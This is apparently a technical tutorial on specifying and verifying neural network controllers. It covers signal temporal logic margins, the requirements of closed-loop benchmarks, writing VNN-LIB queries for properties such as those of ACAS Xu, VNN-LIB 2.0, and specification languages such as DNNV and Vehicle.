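Two runs can satisfy the same formula by very different margins. Fainekos and Pappas compare two signals that must rise above 10 within two time units after falling below −10. Both do, but one barely does, and a little noise makes it fail. A yes-or-no result doesn't show this difference, so they assign a number to each pair of formula and run. The literature calls this number "robustness", but "margin" avoids confusion with local robustness, which concerns small changes to a network's input.

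For a condition on one variable, the margin is the distance to the threshold, positive if the condition is true and negative if it is false. For "x ≤ c" at time t it is c − x(t). The margins of larger formulas follow recursively:

- "True" has margin +∞.
- The margin of ¬φ is minus the margin of φ.
- The margin of φ₁ ∨ φ₂ is the larger of the two margins, and that of φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is the smaller.
- For φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, consider each possible time t₁ in the interval. Take the smallest number among the margin of φ₂ at t₁ and the margins of φ₁ before t₁. The margin of the formula is the largest value that any t₁ gives.

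With "true" on the left of until, the margins before t₁ are infinite, so they don't affect the minimum. The margin of F[a,b] φ is therefore the largest margin of φ in the interval. G[a,b] φ is equivalent to ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, and each negation changes the sign of the margin, so its margin is the smallest margin of φ in the interval. In continuous time, suprema and infima replace the largest and smallest values.

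Here are the numbers for the small controller's run from x = 1:

| Step | x | Margin of x ≤ 1.2 | Margin of x ≤ −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.75 | 1.95 | 0.35 |

"Always x ≤ 1.2" has margin 0.2, the smallest entry in its column. Later steps cannot lower it, because x keeps falling. "x ≤ −0.4 within 3 steps" has margin 0.1, the largest entry from step 0 to step 3. With a deadline of 2 steps, the largest entry is −0.4, so the run violates the formula. On the track, x ≤ −0.4 means the trolley is within 1.2 metres of the dock. It is 2 metres away after two seconds, 80 centimetres too far, and 1 metre away after three seconds, with 20 centimetres to spare.

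In an until formula, waiting longer can improve the margin of the right side but worsen that of the left. For example, (u ≥ 0.9) U[0,4] (x ≤ −0.4) requires the trolley to keep up its speed until it is near the dock. At step 3, the right side has margin 0.1 and the left side has had margin 0.1 at all three earlier steps, so this step gives 0.1. At step 4, the right side's margin rises to 0.35, but u has already dropped to 0.5 at step 3, giving the left side a margin of −0.4, so this step gives −0.4. The formula's margin is the larger of the two results, 0.1. Because this margin combines a position with a speed, it depends on the units of each.

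Fainekos and Pappas prove that if the margin is not zero, any run whose distance from the original is always less than the margin gets the same verdict. A run that stays less than 0.1 from the one above therefore still meets the three-step deadline. The margin limits how far the run may deviate, but the disturbance needed to cause that deviation depends on the system. For the small controller, starting at 1.05 instead of 1 shifts the first four states by 0.05, which is harmless. In a plant that amplifies errors, the same initial shift could grow to 0.1, the whole margin, by step 3. The margin also doesn't measure spare time, so a run that meets its deadline with a margin of 0.1 may fail if the deadline is one step earlier, as the run above does.

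A margin of zero is not enough to determine whether a run satisfies a formula. The run from x = 1 satisfies "always x ≤ 1" and violates "always x < 1", but both formulas have margin 0 because the distance to a boundary does not depend on whether the boundary belongs to the set of allowed values. The docking requirement from the previous section also has margin 0, since u = 0.25 and the limit is 0.25.

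The margin can also understate how much disturbance a run tolerates. Fainekos and Pappas take a signal that stays at 0 and require it always to lie in (−1, 2) or in (−2, 1). Together the intervals cover (−2, 2), so the signal could move by almost 2 without violating the formula. But the formula's margin is only 1, because each interval alone gives a margin of 1. If the two sets are instead "at least 0" and "at most 0", every signal satisfies the formula, yet this signal's margin is 0. The margin is exact for a satisfied formula built only from "and" and "always", so the 0.2 above is the largest safe deviation.

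*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) defines the margin for STL using the value of h instead of the distance. This is simpler to compute, but the margin then depends on how an engineer writes the inequality. For example, "2x ≤ 2.4" has twice the margin of "x ≤ 1.2". The algorithm in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler) computes the margin of a recorded run in time proportional to the length of the signal.

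A recording contains only samples of the trolley's continuous motion. Fainekos and Pappas show that a margin computed from samples can guarantee that the property also holds between samples if the signal cannot move further than the margin in between. The trolley's x changes by at most 0.5 per second and every moment is within half a second of a sample, so x is always within 0.25 of a sampled value. The margin of 0.2 for "always x ≤ 1.2" is too small for this argument, although the property does hold here because x only falls. Sampling twice as often would halve the bound to 0.125, which is less than the margin.

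### "Always" without a plant

Temporal operators also appear in specifications that contain no time. Parameshwaran and Wang verify networks that steer a car from camera images. One requirement is that the network steers left for every image in a set of left-turn images. They compute the smallest and largest steering outputs over this set, F_min and F_max, and write

□({F_min, F_max} ∈ A_left),

where A_left contains the outputs that turn the car left. F_min and F_max are two fixed numbers. The condition in brackets is therefore true at every step or at none, and replacing □ with ◇, or deleting it, would not change the verdict. The only sensible reading of "always" here is "for every input in the set", and the minimum and maximum already take care of that. For the small controller, the same formula would be □({0, 1} ∈ [0, 1]), which is just as true of the trolley with its motor wired backwards.

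The notation is harmless as long as readers don't take it for a statement about driving. A single-network property supports such a statement only with the extra premise that every input during the run lies in X. It then follows that every output during the run lies in A. Whether the inputs stay in X depends on the car and the road.

To express more than this, the specification needs something that changes over time. This is usually a plant, because each action then determines the next input, but a sequence of inputs can be enough. Suppose u must never change by more than 0.1 from one step to the next. If inputs can jump freely, the small controller violates this requirement, since moving from x = −1 to x = 1 changes u from 0 to 1. If x changes by at most 0.1 per step, the requirement holds, because u never changes by more than x does. The real trolley exceeds that limit. Its x changes by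 0.5 in a step, and u falls from 1 to 0.5 between steps 2 and 3.

A network with memory is a third possibility, since its output can change while its input stays the same. For example, a network might store a value m, replace it at each step with the average of m and the input, and output the result. If m starts at 0 and the input stays at 1, the first three outputs are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. "The output reaches 0.8 within three steps" is a real temporal property even without a plant, although the engineer still has to specify the input sequence.

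### Translating the competition's requirements

The closed-loop benchmarks described by Sasaki and colleagues have plants and deadlines, so STL fits them well. The competition report states the requirements in a mixture of English and formulas. These are translations of six of them:

| Benchmark | STL formula |
|---|---|
| Single pendulum | G[0.5,1] (0 ≤ θ ≤ 1) |
| TORA, remain | G[0,20] (all four state variables lie in [−2, 2]) |
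| TORA, reach | F[0,5] (−0.1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.2 ∧ −0.9 ≤ x₂ ≤ −0.6) |
| Cart-pole | G[8,10] (x₁, x₃ and x₄ all lie in [−0.001, 0.001]) |
| Navigation | G[0,6] ¬(1 ≤ x ≤ 2 ∧ 1 ≤ y ≤ 2) ∧ F[6,6] (−0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 ∧ −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5) |
| Cruise control | G[0,5] (gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 · own speed) |

The pendulum starts at an angle θ between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright and has half a second to enter the permitted band, where it must stay until the end of the first second. The result tables label this instance "reach", but a formula with F ("eventually") would be much weaker, since it would accept a pendulum that swings through the band once. The band is also so wide that a pendulum leaning at 50 degrees for the whole half second satisfies the requirement, so a proof doesn't show that the controller balances the pendulum.

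TORA is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside that is meant to bring the cart to rest at x₁ = 0. The reach formula doesn't require this, because the cart is still moving in the goal set, with a velocity x₂ between −0.9 and −0.6. The set is only 0.3 wide in x₁, so the cart leaves it within half a second, and "reach and stay" would be impossible. The formula also lets each run reach the goal at a different time. For the small controller, the runs from x = 1 and x = 0 both reach −0.5 within three steps, one at step 3 and the other at step 1, but they are never there together. A tool that requires all runs to be in the goal at the same time therefore checks a stronger property than the formula.

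In the cart-pole benchmark, a cart balances a pole by moving along a rail. The formula expresses "after a settling time of 8 seconds" as an interval from 8 to 10 seconds, when the benchmark stops. The variables are the cart's position x₁, the pole's angle x₃ and the pole's angular velocity x₄. The rail runs from −0.5 to 0.5, but the formula allows the cart to run off the end in the first 8 seconds. Ruling this out would require adding G[0,10] (−0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5). A pole that swings round once and then balances perfectly violates the formula because its angle is 2π rather than 0.

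For the navigating robot, the interval [6,6] is a single moment, so a robot that reaches the goal after five seconds and has left it by six violates the requirement. It would satisfy the requirement under F[0,6]. The margin also depends on how the formula describes a set. The point (3, 3) is about 1.41 from the nearest corner of the obstacle in a straight line, but the condition "not in the obstacle" has margin 1 there when it is written as four inequalities, because the recursion takes the largest of their four margins.

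The cruise-control text describes a check for a collision, but its formula requires a safe distance. At a speed of 30, the required gap is 52. Keeping that gap rules out a collision, but a car with a gap of 50 violates the formula without having collided.

STL can also express curved limits. A spacecraft docking benchmark requires the speed to stay below 0.2 + 0.002054 times the distance to the target for 40 seconds, so the allowed speed falls as the spacecraft approaches. At the corner of the starting set with the smallest distance and the highest speed, the limit is about 0.403 and the speed is about 0.396, so a run from there begins with a margin of only 0.007.

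### Where the wording leaves a choice

The quadrotor's goal is to "stabilize" its altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and "remain within these bounds", with a horizon of 5 seconds. (The text says "attitude" here but defines the variable as altitude.) The altitude starts between −0.4 and 0.4, so it cannot be within the bounds the whole time, and the text gives no settling time.

F[0,5] (in the region) does not express the word "remain". "It enters at some time up to 5 seconds and stays until 5 seconds" sounds better, but it only requires the quadrotor to be in the region at the final moment, because a quadrotor that enters at exactly 5 seconds satisfies it. F[0,5] G[0,5] (in the region) requires five seconds inside the region, so a check may need ten seconds of flight, twice the stated horizon. The most natural formula is probably G[T,5] (in the region) with a settling time T, but somebody has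 to choose T. With T = 4.9 the requirement is almost the same as the final-moment version, while T = 1 requires a much faster controller.

The attitude-control benchmark, which concerns a rotating rigid body, contains a contradiction. Its specification is that the system "should not reach" an unsafe set within 3 seconds, which is G[0,3] ¬(in the unsafe set). The next sentence is "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." Taken literally, the task is to find at least one starting state whose run enters the unsafe set. A reader who negates only the formula, and still applies it to every run, might try to prove that every run enters the set, which is a much stronger claim. "Specification" may instead refer to reaching the unsafe set, in which case the task is to prove that no run does.

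Three of the four competing tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, report the benchmark as verified, so their developers evidently chose the last reading. The result table marks the benchmark as falsified for the fourth tool, immrax, but the accompanying text describes it as verified. A formula with an explicit "for every starting state" would have prevented this confusion.

Some requirements also depend on conditions outside the formula. In a benchmark about two aircraft, the own aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of ten steps, whichever acceleration the pilot chooses from those the advisory allows. The STL formula doesn't include the pilot's possible choices, which determine the runs that the proof must cover. The organisers let tools that cannot handle all choices assume a fixed rule, such as always taking the middle acceleration, so these tools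 prove the same formula for fewer runs.

Sasaki and colleagues still distribute these specifications as a plain text file. They suggest creating a standard format for closed loops, modelled on VNN-LIB, the query language that verifiers of single networks share.

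## Writing a single-network property as a VNN-LIB query

A verifier for single networks reads two files. One contains the network, usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that common training frameworks can export. The other contains a VNN-LIB query, which lists constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. The verifier either finds an input that meets all of them and returns "sat" (satisfiable), or proves that no such input exists and returns "unsat". A property covers every input, but the verifier searches for a single one, so the query has to describe a violation of the property, a reversal that writers easily get wrong.

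### Negating the property

"For every x in X, f(x) is in A" means that if x is in X, then f(x) is in A. An "if... then" statement fails only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The negation is therefore

some x in X has f(x) outside A.

The query keeps the property's input constraints unchanged and negates its output condition. The property holds if the verifier returns unsat, while a sat result gives an input that is a counterexample.

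Suppose the small controller has to keep u in [0, 0.9] for every x in [−1, 1]. This property is false, because u = 1 at x = 0.5. An output violates it by being below 0 or above 0.9, so the query is:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (or (< Y_0 0.0) (> Y_0 0.9)))
```

X_0 is the input and Y_0 is the output. Operators come before their arguments, so `(>= X_0 -1.0)` means X_0 ≥ −1. All assertions must hold at once, and X_0 = 0.5 satisfies them, so the answer is `sat`.

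If the writer splits the last line into two assertions, `(< Y_0 0.0)` and `(> Y_0 0.9)`, the output has to be below 0 and above 0.9 at once. This is impossible, so the solver returns unsat for every network, and the false property appears to hold. If the writer forgets the negation and asserts that Y_0 lies in [0, 0.9], the solver returns sat with an input such as x = −0.5, where the controller behaves correctly. This mistake is easier to notice because the supposed counterexample is visibly harmless, whereas a wrong unsat result comes with no example to inspect. One quick test is to tighten the limit until the property is certainly false and check that the result changes to sat.

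### The ACAS Xu properties

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defined ten properties of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks to test a solver that extends the simplex method for linear programming to ReLUs. The outputs Y_0 to Y_4 are the scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

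| Property | Required | Violation to assert | Verdicts in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y_0 is at most 1500 | Y_0 > 1500 | holds on 41 networks, unknown on 4 |
| 2 | Y_0 is not the highest | Y_0 ≥ every other score | holds on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3, 4 | Y_0 is not the lowest | Y_0 ≤ every other score | both hold on 42 |
| 5 | Y_4 is the lowest | some other score < Y_4 | holds on 1 |
| 6, 10 | Y_0 is the lowest | some other score < Y_0 | each holds on 1 |
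| 7 | neither Y_3 nor Y_4 is the lowest | Y_3 ≤ every other score, or Y_4 ≤ every other score | unknown on 1 |
| 8 | Y_0 or Y_1 is the lowest | Y_2, Y_3 or Y_4 is below both Y_0 and Y_1 | violated on 1 |
| 9 | Y_3 is the lowest | some other score < Y_3 | holds on 1 |

"Lowest" includes ties here, so the violation of property 3 uses ≤ and that of property 5 uses <. The direct negation of property 8 is "some score is below Y_0, and some score is below Y_1". A VNN-COMP query has to be a list of alternatives, each a list of inequalities, so the writer has to rearrange this negation. If neither Y_0 nor Y_1 is the lowest, one of the other three scores is, and that score is below both. This gives three alternatives with two inequalities each.

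The definition of property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict" for an approaching intruder straight ahead, gives physical bounds, but the networks expect scaled inputs. To scale a value, the writer subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed range:

| Input | Physical bounds | Mean | Range | Scaled bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_0, distance | 1500 to 1800 feet | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.303532 to −0.298552 |
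| X_1, angle to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | 0 | 2π | −0.009550 to 0.009550 |
| X_2, intruder's relative heading | 3.10 to π radians | 0 | 2π | 0.493380 to 0.5 |
| X_3, own speed | 980 to 1200 feet per second | 650 | 1100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| X_4, intruder's speed | 960 to 1200 feet per second | 600 | 1200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The definition has no upper limits for the heading and the two speeds. The values π and 1200 come from the overall ranges that the networks cover. The scaled bounds are rounded outwards, because rounding inwards would leave a thin strip of inputs unchecked. The query is then:

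```
(assert (>= X_0 -0.303532))  ; at least 1500 feet away
(assert (<= X_0 -0.298552))  ; at most 1800 feet away
(assert (>= X_1 -0.009550))  ; no more than 0.06 radians
(assert (<= X_1 0.009550))   ;   to either side
(assert (>= X_2 0.493380))   ; flying towards us
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
(assert (>= X_3 0.3))        ; own speed at least 980
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
(assert (>= X_4 0.3))        ; intruder's speed at least 960
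(assert (<= X_4 0.5))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))        ; "clear of conflict" beats
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))        ;   or ties with every
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))        ;   other advisory
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The last four lines can be separate assertions because all four must be true for a violation. They need no scaling, since the five scores share one scale. Property 1 compares a score with a fixed number, 1500, which must be scaled to about 3.9911.

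The box covers fewer cases than the English sentence. Headings run from −π to π, and at both ends the intruder is flying straight towards the own aircraft. The box contains only headings from 3.10 radians upwards, so it excludes an intruder with a heading of −3.12, which is also flying almost directly at the own aircraft. A proof of property 3 therefore covers only intruders that deviate slightly to one side of the head-on course.

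The query also doesn't record which network it applies to. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Katz and colleagues did not apply property 3 to the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until loss of separation. VNN-COMP drops this exception and checks all 45, as they also did in later work. MathWorks' worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, does the same and finds property 3 violated on exactly those three networks. These verdicts don't reveal a fault, since "clear of conflict" is probably a reasonable advisory when the aircraft have at least a minute of vertical separation left.

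A user can also choose the wrong file. According to another MathWorks page, the file names give the index of the time first and that of the previous advisory second, but in the page's own example the indices 3 and 2 stand for "weak right" and one second, which is the reverse order. The company's networks also have their scores multiplied by −1 so that the highest wins. On such a network, the query above would search for inputs where "clear of conflict" is the worst advisory. For property 4, Katz and colleagues give the intruder a speed of 700 to 800 feet per second, while the table in the MathWorks example has 0 to 400, so a verdict on "property 4" needs to be reported with its bounds.

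The ten properties are no longer hard to decide. Katz and colleagues needed about four and a half days of computing for the 41 proofs of property 1. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools decided all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds per combination.

### Strict and non-strict inequalities

The small controller satisfies "u ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1]", and its largest output on that interval is exactly 1. A violation would be an output above 1, so the output line is `(assert (> Y_0 1.0))`. The answer is unsat because no input in the interval produces such an output.

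Replacing `>` with `>=` changes the solver's answer to sat. That answer is correct, because the output at x = 0.5 is exactly 1, which satisfies `(>= Y_0 1.0)`, and every other x from 0 to 1 also satisfies the constraint. But it makes a property that holds appear to be violated.

Some tools don't support strict inequalities. The parser of Agate, a new entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, lacked them when its developer submitted it, and Reluplex stores constraints as bounds of the form l ≤ x ≤ u, which include their endpoints. An unsat answer to the `>=` query still proves the property, because every output above 1 is also at least 1. A sat answer is inconclusive until someone runs the network on the returned input and checks whether the output exceeds 1. The `>=` query can't prove the property for the small controller, because the output equals 1 on half of the input set, which makes the query sat.

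The usual fix is to move the threshold. The query with `(>= Y_0 1.001)` is unsat, which proves that u is always below 1.001, so the trolley exceeds its limit by less than a millimetre per second, if at all. Any sat answer would be a real violation of u ≤ 1. This is normally good enough for a physical speed limit, as long as the writer reports u < 1.001 as the proven property.

Sometimes the requirement is strict. If u must stay below 1, then u = 1 is a violation, so `>=` exactly negates the requirement and the small controller fails it.

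### VNN-LIB 1.0 and its faults

The first version of VNN-LIB was a subset of SMT-LIB, an older query language for general-purpose logic solvers. Its simplicity made it easy to adopt, and VNN-COMP has used it since the competition's second edition. But Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that nobody had formally defined the first version's syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted incompatible variants. Nobody had formally defined what a query means either, so developers could not prove that a solver or translator handled queries correctly.

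Version 1.0 also had no way to state whether the solver should treat numbers as exact or rounded. A query could refer to only one network, with one input array and one output array. Each input needed its own lines, so queries grew with the number of inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property for a network with 792 inputs that takes one line in mathematical notation but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

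In practice, many tools expected an even narrower form, with an interval for each input and separate constraints on the outputs. In VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, the function that loads property 3 returns only a list of lower bounds, a list of upper bounds and the output constraints. This form cannot express a condition that relates an output to an input.

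Some benchmarks work around such limits by changing the network. The LinearizeNN benchmark compares the output of an aircraft taxiing controller with a linear function of its inputs. It adds a connection that copies the inputs to the output side, then a layer that computes the comparison. A power grid benchmark needs sines and cosines to check whether a predicted solution obeys the laws of the grid, so it includes those calculations in the network. Other benchmarks merge two networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents solvers from reusing results from one copy for the other, and that the verified file is no longer the one that runs in the product.

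### VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025, together with parsers for several programming languages. The paper by Roy and colleagues, which followed in May 2026, gives its theoretical foundations. A query now has a version number, one or more network declarations, and then the assertions. Without the version line, "u ≤ 1" for the small controller becomes:

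```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

Each declaration gives a name, an element type and a shape. The shape `[1]` means an array with one entry, and `X[0]` is that entry, since counting starts at zero. The names needn't match those in the ONNX file. When a network has several inputs or outputs, the solver matches them by order, so engineers can export the network again without rewriting the query.

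VNN-LIB now defines the meaning of a query exactly. Given the network files, a query is true if some assignment of values to all declared inputs makes every assertion true. The inputs determine the outputs, so the solver searches only over inputs. Writers still have to negate properties by hand because the grammar has "and", "or" and six comparisons, but no "not" or "for every".

Assertions can combine inputs and outputs by addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the small controller satisfies u ≥ 0.5x + 0.5 on [−1, 1], and the violation is a single line:

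`(assert (< Y[0] (+ (* 0.5 X[0]) 0.5)))`

LinearizeNN's comparison has this form, so it no longer requires a modified network. The ACAS Xu scaling could also move into the assertions. The upper limit on distance would become `(<= (+ (* 60261.0 X[0]) 19791.091) 1800.0)`, which a reader can check against the requirement in feet. The language still lacks sine and cosine.

Roy and colleagues write that version 1.0 had the same arithmetic, but Ladner and colleagues write that it lacked linear arithmetic constraints. Version 1.0 had no official grammar, so support for arithmetic probably varied between tools.

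A declaration can also name a value inside the network. If the outputs of the small controller's two neurons are named "relu_out" in the ONNX file, the line `(declare-hidden Z real [2] "relu_out")` makes them available as Z[0] and Z[1]. A query with X[0] ≤ 0 and Z[1] > 0 is then unsat, which proves that the second neuron is inactive for negative inputs. The name "relu_out" has to match the ONNX file, unlike the names of inputs and outputs, so a new export that changes it breaks the query.

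### Element types and the network theory

The element type determines which arithmetic the verdict applies to. Controllers usually run with 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32), which have about seven significant digits, but many solvers calculate as if the numbers were exact. Suppose a network computes u = (x + 1) − x, and the property is that u ≥ 1 for every x in [0, 1]. The property holds in exact arithmetic, because u is always 1. In float32, it fails at x = 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006. The sum x + 1 needs more digits than float32 has, so the computer rounds it to 1. Subtracting x then gives u = 0.99999994, which is less than 1.

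In version 1.0, a query could not specify whether the verdict should apply to the rounded calculation or to exact arithmetic. In version 2.0, `float32` in the declarations requires an answer about the rounded calculation, while `real` permits the solver to use exact arithmetic. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a proof with `real` may not hold for the running program, but they included the type because leaving it out would have made many existing solvers non-compliant. A query that uses `real` must use it throughout.

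VNN-LIB also requires both sides of a comparison to have the same type, even where a conversion would be harmless, such as from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers. A query therefore cannot directly compare the integer outputs of a compressed network with the float32 outputs of the original.

A query's meaning also depends on what the network file means, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues quote its documentation, which describes the convolution operator as one that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". ONNX also keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any network format must supply: its number types, what counts as a network, which function each network computes, and how comparison and arithmetic work. Each version of ONNX's operator set corresponds to one theory. If a new version adds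 a number type, only the theory changes, not the query language. The solver reads the version from the network file and should report an error if a query uses files with different versions.

They also formalised the standard in Agda, a system for computer-checked mathematics, which rules out contradictions between the standard's syntax and its meaning. The formalisation is rigorous, but it depends on a theory of ONNX that nobody has written yet. A working group has been developing formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

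### Comparing two runs of one network

Some requirements relate two evaluations of the same network. For the trolley, a sensible one is that it never moves more slowly when it is further from the dock: for all x and v in [−1, 1] with x ≤ v, f(x) ≤ f(v). This property is called monotonicity. A violation consists of two positions with x ≤ v and f(x) > f(v), so the query declares the network twice:

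```
(declare-network near
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network far
  (equal-to near)
  (declare-input V real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (<= V[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

The line `(equal-to near)` means that both declarations refer to the same file. The answer is unsat. If both positions are at most 0, the outputs are x + 1 and v + 1, which are in the right order. If v is above 0, its output is 1, the largest possible output.

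The strict inequality is necessary here. With `>=` in the last line, the solver could choose x = v, making the two outputs equal, so the query would be satisfiable for every network, monotone or not. A tool without strict inequalities has to check for a drop of at least some fixed size, using a constraint such as `(>= (- Y[0] W[0]) 0.001)`.

Two copies of the network can also express a limit on how quickly the output changes. To check that u changes by at most 0.1 when x changes by at most 0.1, the query requires X[0] and V[0] to differ by at most 0.1 and asserts that Y[0] − W[0] exceeds 0.1. The case where W[0] is larger needs no separate line, because swapping the two inputs turns it into the first case. For networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a controller before and after retraining, the declaration uses `isomorphic-to` instead of `equal-to`.

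These queries are harder than those about a single evaluation. Bounding each output separately doesn't help, since both range over [0, 1] and the bounds allow Y[0] = 1 with W[0] = 0. The solver must track how the two copies depend on x and v together. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used two copies side by side to try to prove a similar property, that small input changes never cause large output changes anywhere in the input space. They succeeded only on small networks, because two copies have twice as many ReLUs and the inputs aren't confined to a small region. Roy and colleagues expect the explicit declarations to help considerably, because a solver can transfer bounds from one copy to the other, but they give no measurements.

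### Adoption in VNN-COMP 2026

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions of the language. Tools fell back on the 1.0 file when they met a construct they didn't know, so this says more about the benchmark authors than about the tools. The extended track is more informative, because four of its six benchmarks existed only in version 2.0:

| Benchmark | Networks | Queries |
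|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, non-linear | 1 | 50 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 50 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 31 | 50 |
| Smart turn, multimodal | 1 | 50 |

Together they make up 200 of the competition's 3,618 problems. The competition report doesn't yet include their descriptions, which the organisers are still waiting for. Judging by the names, the ACAS Xu pair uses several network declarations, the cruise control benchmark multiplies variables, and the last one has more than one input.

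Six of the 13 tools scored points in the extended track. α,β-CROWN had the best result on all six benchmarks, so at least one leading tool can handle the new constructs. CORA entered only the two ACAS Xu benchmarks and earned 158 of 200 possible points. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, even if it does not solve the benchmark completely. SobolBox still reads only version 1.0. To make such differences visible, the standard includes a command that solvers use to report the features they support, and the VNN-LIB project collects the reports in a public database. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

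### What a query cannot express

VNN-LIB has no temporal operators such as "always" or "eventually", and each query contains a fixed number of network evaluations. A query can encode a few steps of a closed loop by declaring one copy of the network per step. For the small system, the assertion `(== V[0] (- X[0] (* 0.5 Y[0])))` sets the second copy's input to the state after the first step. This works because the plant has a simple formula and the number of steps is fixed, so such a query cannot cover a run of unlimited length.

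VNN-LIB also cannot express differential equations, since it has no derivatives and only polynomial arithmetic. An engineer has to replace the plant with a model the solver accepts. For example, the LSNC-ReLU benchmark on quadrotor stability uses a small ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's motion. A proof then applies to the approximation, and someone has to separately bound how much it differs from the real aircraft.

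The third limit concerns properties that mix "for every" with "there is". Suppose a network reads the trolley's position and a motor setting and predicts the resulting speed. The requirement "for every position, there is a setting that keeps the speed below 0.25" has the negation "there is a position where every setting gives at least 0.25". The solver can search for the position, but the language cannot express "every setting", because the solver chooses the value of every input in a query. A legal query could use ten copies of the network to assert that ten listed settings all fail at the same position. An unsat answer would prove the requirement, since at least one of the ten would work at every position, but a sat answer would leave open whether another setting would work.

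## Choosing a higher-level specification language

People usually stop writing queries by hand once a project has more than a few properties. The ACAS Xu query in the previous section has ten input bounds, and someone had to scale and round each one. If the requirement changes from 1,800 feet to 2,000, the writer has to repeat the calculation, and no tool checks that the comment beside a number still matches it. A query about an image also repeats two bounds for every pixel.

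One requirement can also become several queries. According to *Verifying a specification*, in the manual for Vehicle, one of the languages below, verifiers often don't support "or". The docking requirement limits the trolley's speed to between 0 and 0.25 metres per second in the last half metre, so a violation is a speed below 0 or above 0.25. Such a verifier needs a separate query for each case, and the requirement holds only if both are unsat.

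The scaling problem is called the embedding gap. People state requirements in metres and degrees, while the network reads and outputs normalised vectors. The program around the network converts one into the other with an embedding function. For the trolley, this function is x = (p − 2)/2, where p is the distance to the dock. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use the term more narrowly in *Vehicle*, to mean the lack of a practical way to connect a proof about the normalised vectors with a proof about the surrounding system.

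### One property in three languages

Higher-level languages let the writer state the docking requirement directly, with "for every", and leave the negation to a tool. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, embedded their language, DNNP, in Python:

```
from dnnv.properties import *

N = Network("N")
low = (0.0 - 2) / 2
high = (0.5 - 2) / 2

Forall(x, Implies(low <= x <= high,
                  And(0 <= N(x), N(x) <= 0.25)))
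```

A DNNV specification can load a dataset with the same Python code as the training script and let the user set values such as a tolerance when running it. But the writer still has to scale the numbers and can easily mix units. In the DNNV paper's example, which uses a network that classifies images of clothing, the script subtracts 0.2860 from each pixel's brightness and divides the result by 0.3530, so it also divides the permitted change by 0.3530. Without that second division, a user who entered 0.1, meaning a tenth of the brightness range, would check changes of only 0.035.

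The DNNV framework then adapts the problem to the chosen verifier. It simplifies the network, for example by merging a rescaling step into the layer before it, and rewrites the property. If the verifier accepts only robustness properties, which require the highest-scoring class to stay the same, DNNV appends layers that classify each output as a violation or not. For the docking limit, these layers could compute ReLU(−u) + ReLU(u − 0.25), which is positive exactly when u violates the limit.

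DNNV can run 13 verifiers, but those in the 2021 paper don't include α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026. Shriver and colleagues tested which of these verifiers could run on each of 19 existing benchmarks. Of 223 feasible pairs of verifier and benchmark, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 worked with it. DNNV returns sat, unsat or unknown, and it runs the network on every counterexample to confirm that the property is violated.

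*Vehicle* (2022), an earlier paper on the Vehicle language, argues that DNNP is hard to connect to a theorem prover because it has no types and depends on the behaviour of Python. Cordeiro and colleagues add that DNNP lacks quantifiers, but its grammar contains `Forall`.

Vehicle is a typed functional language, so a specification consists of small functions with declared inputs and outputs:

```
@network
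controller : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [1]

normalise : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [1]
normalise p = foreach i . (p ! i - 2) / 2

@property
docking : Bool
docking = forall p . 0 <= p ! 0 <= 0.5 =>
  0 <= controller (normalise p) ! 0 <= 0.25
```

`Tensor Real [1]` is an array with one real number, and `p ! 0` is its first entry. If the writer types `p ! 1`, the compiler reports an error before any verification starts, because the array has no second entry.

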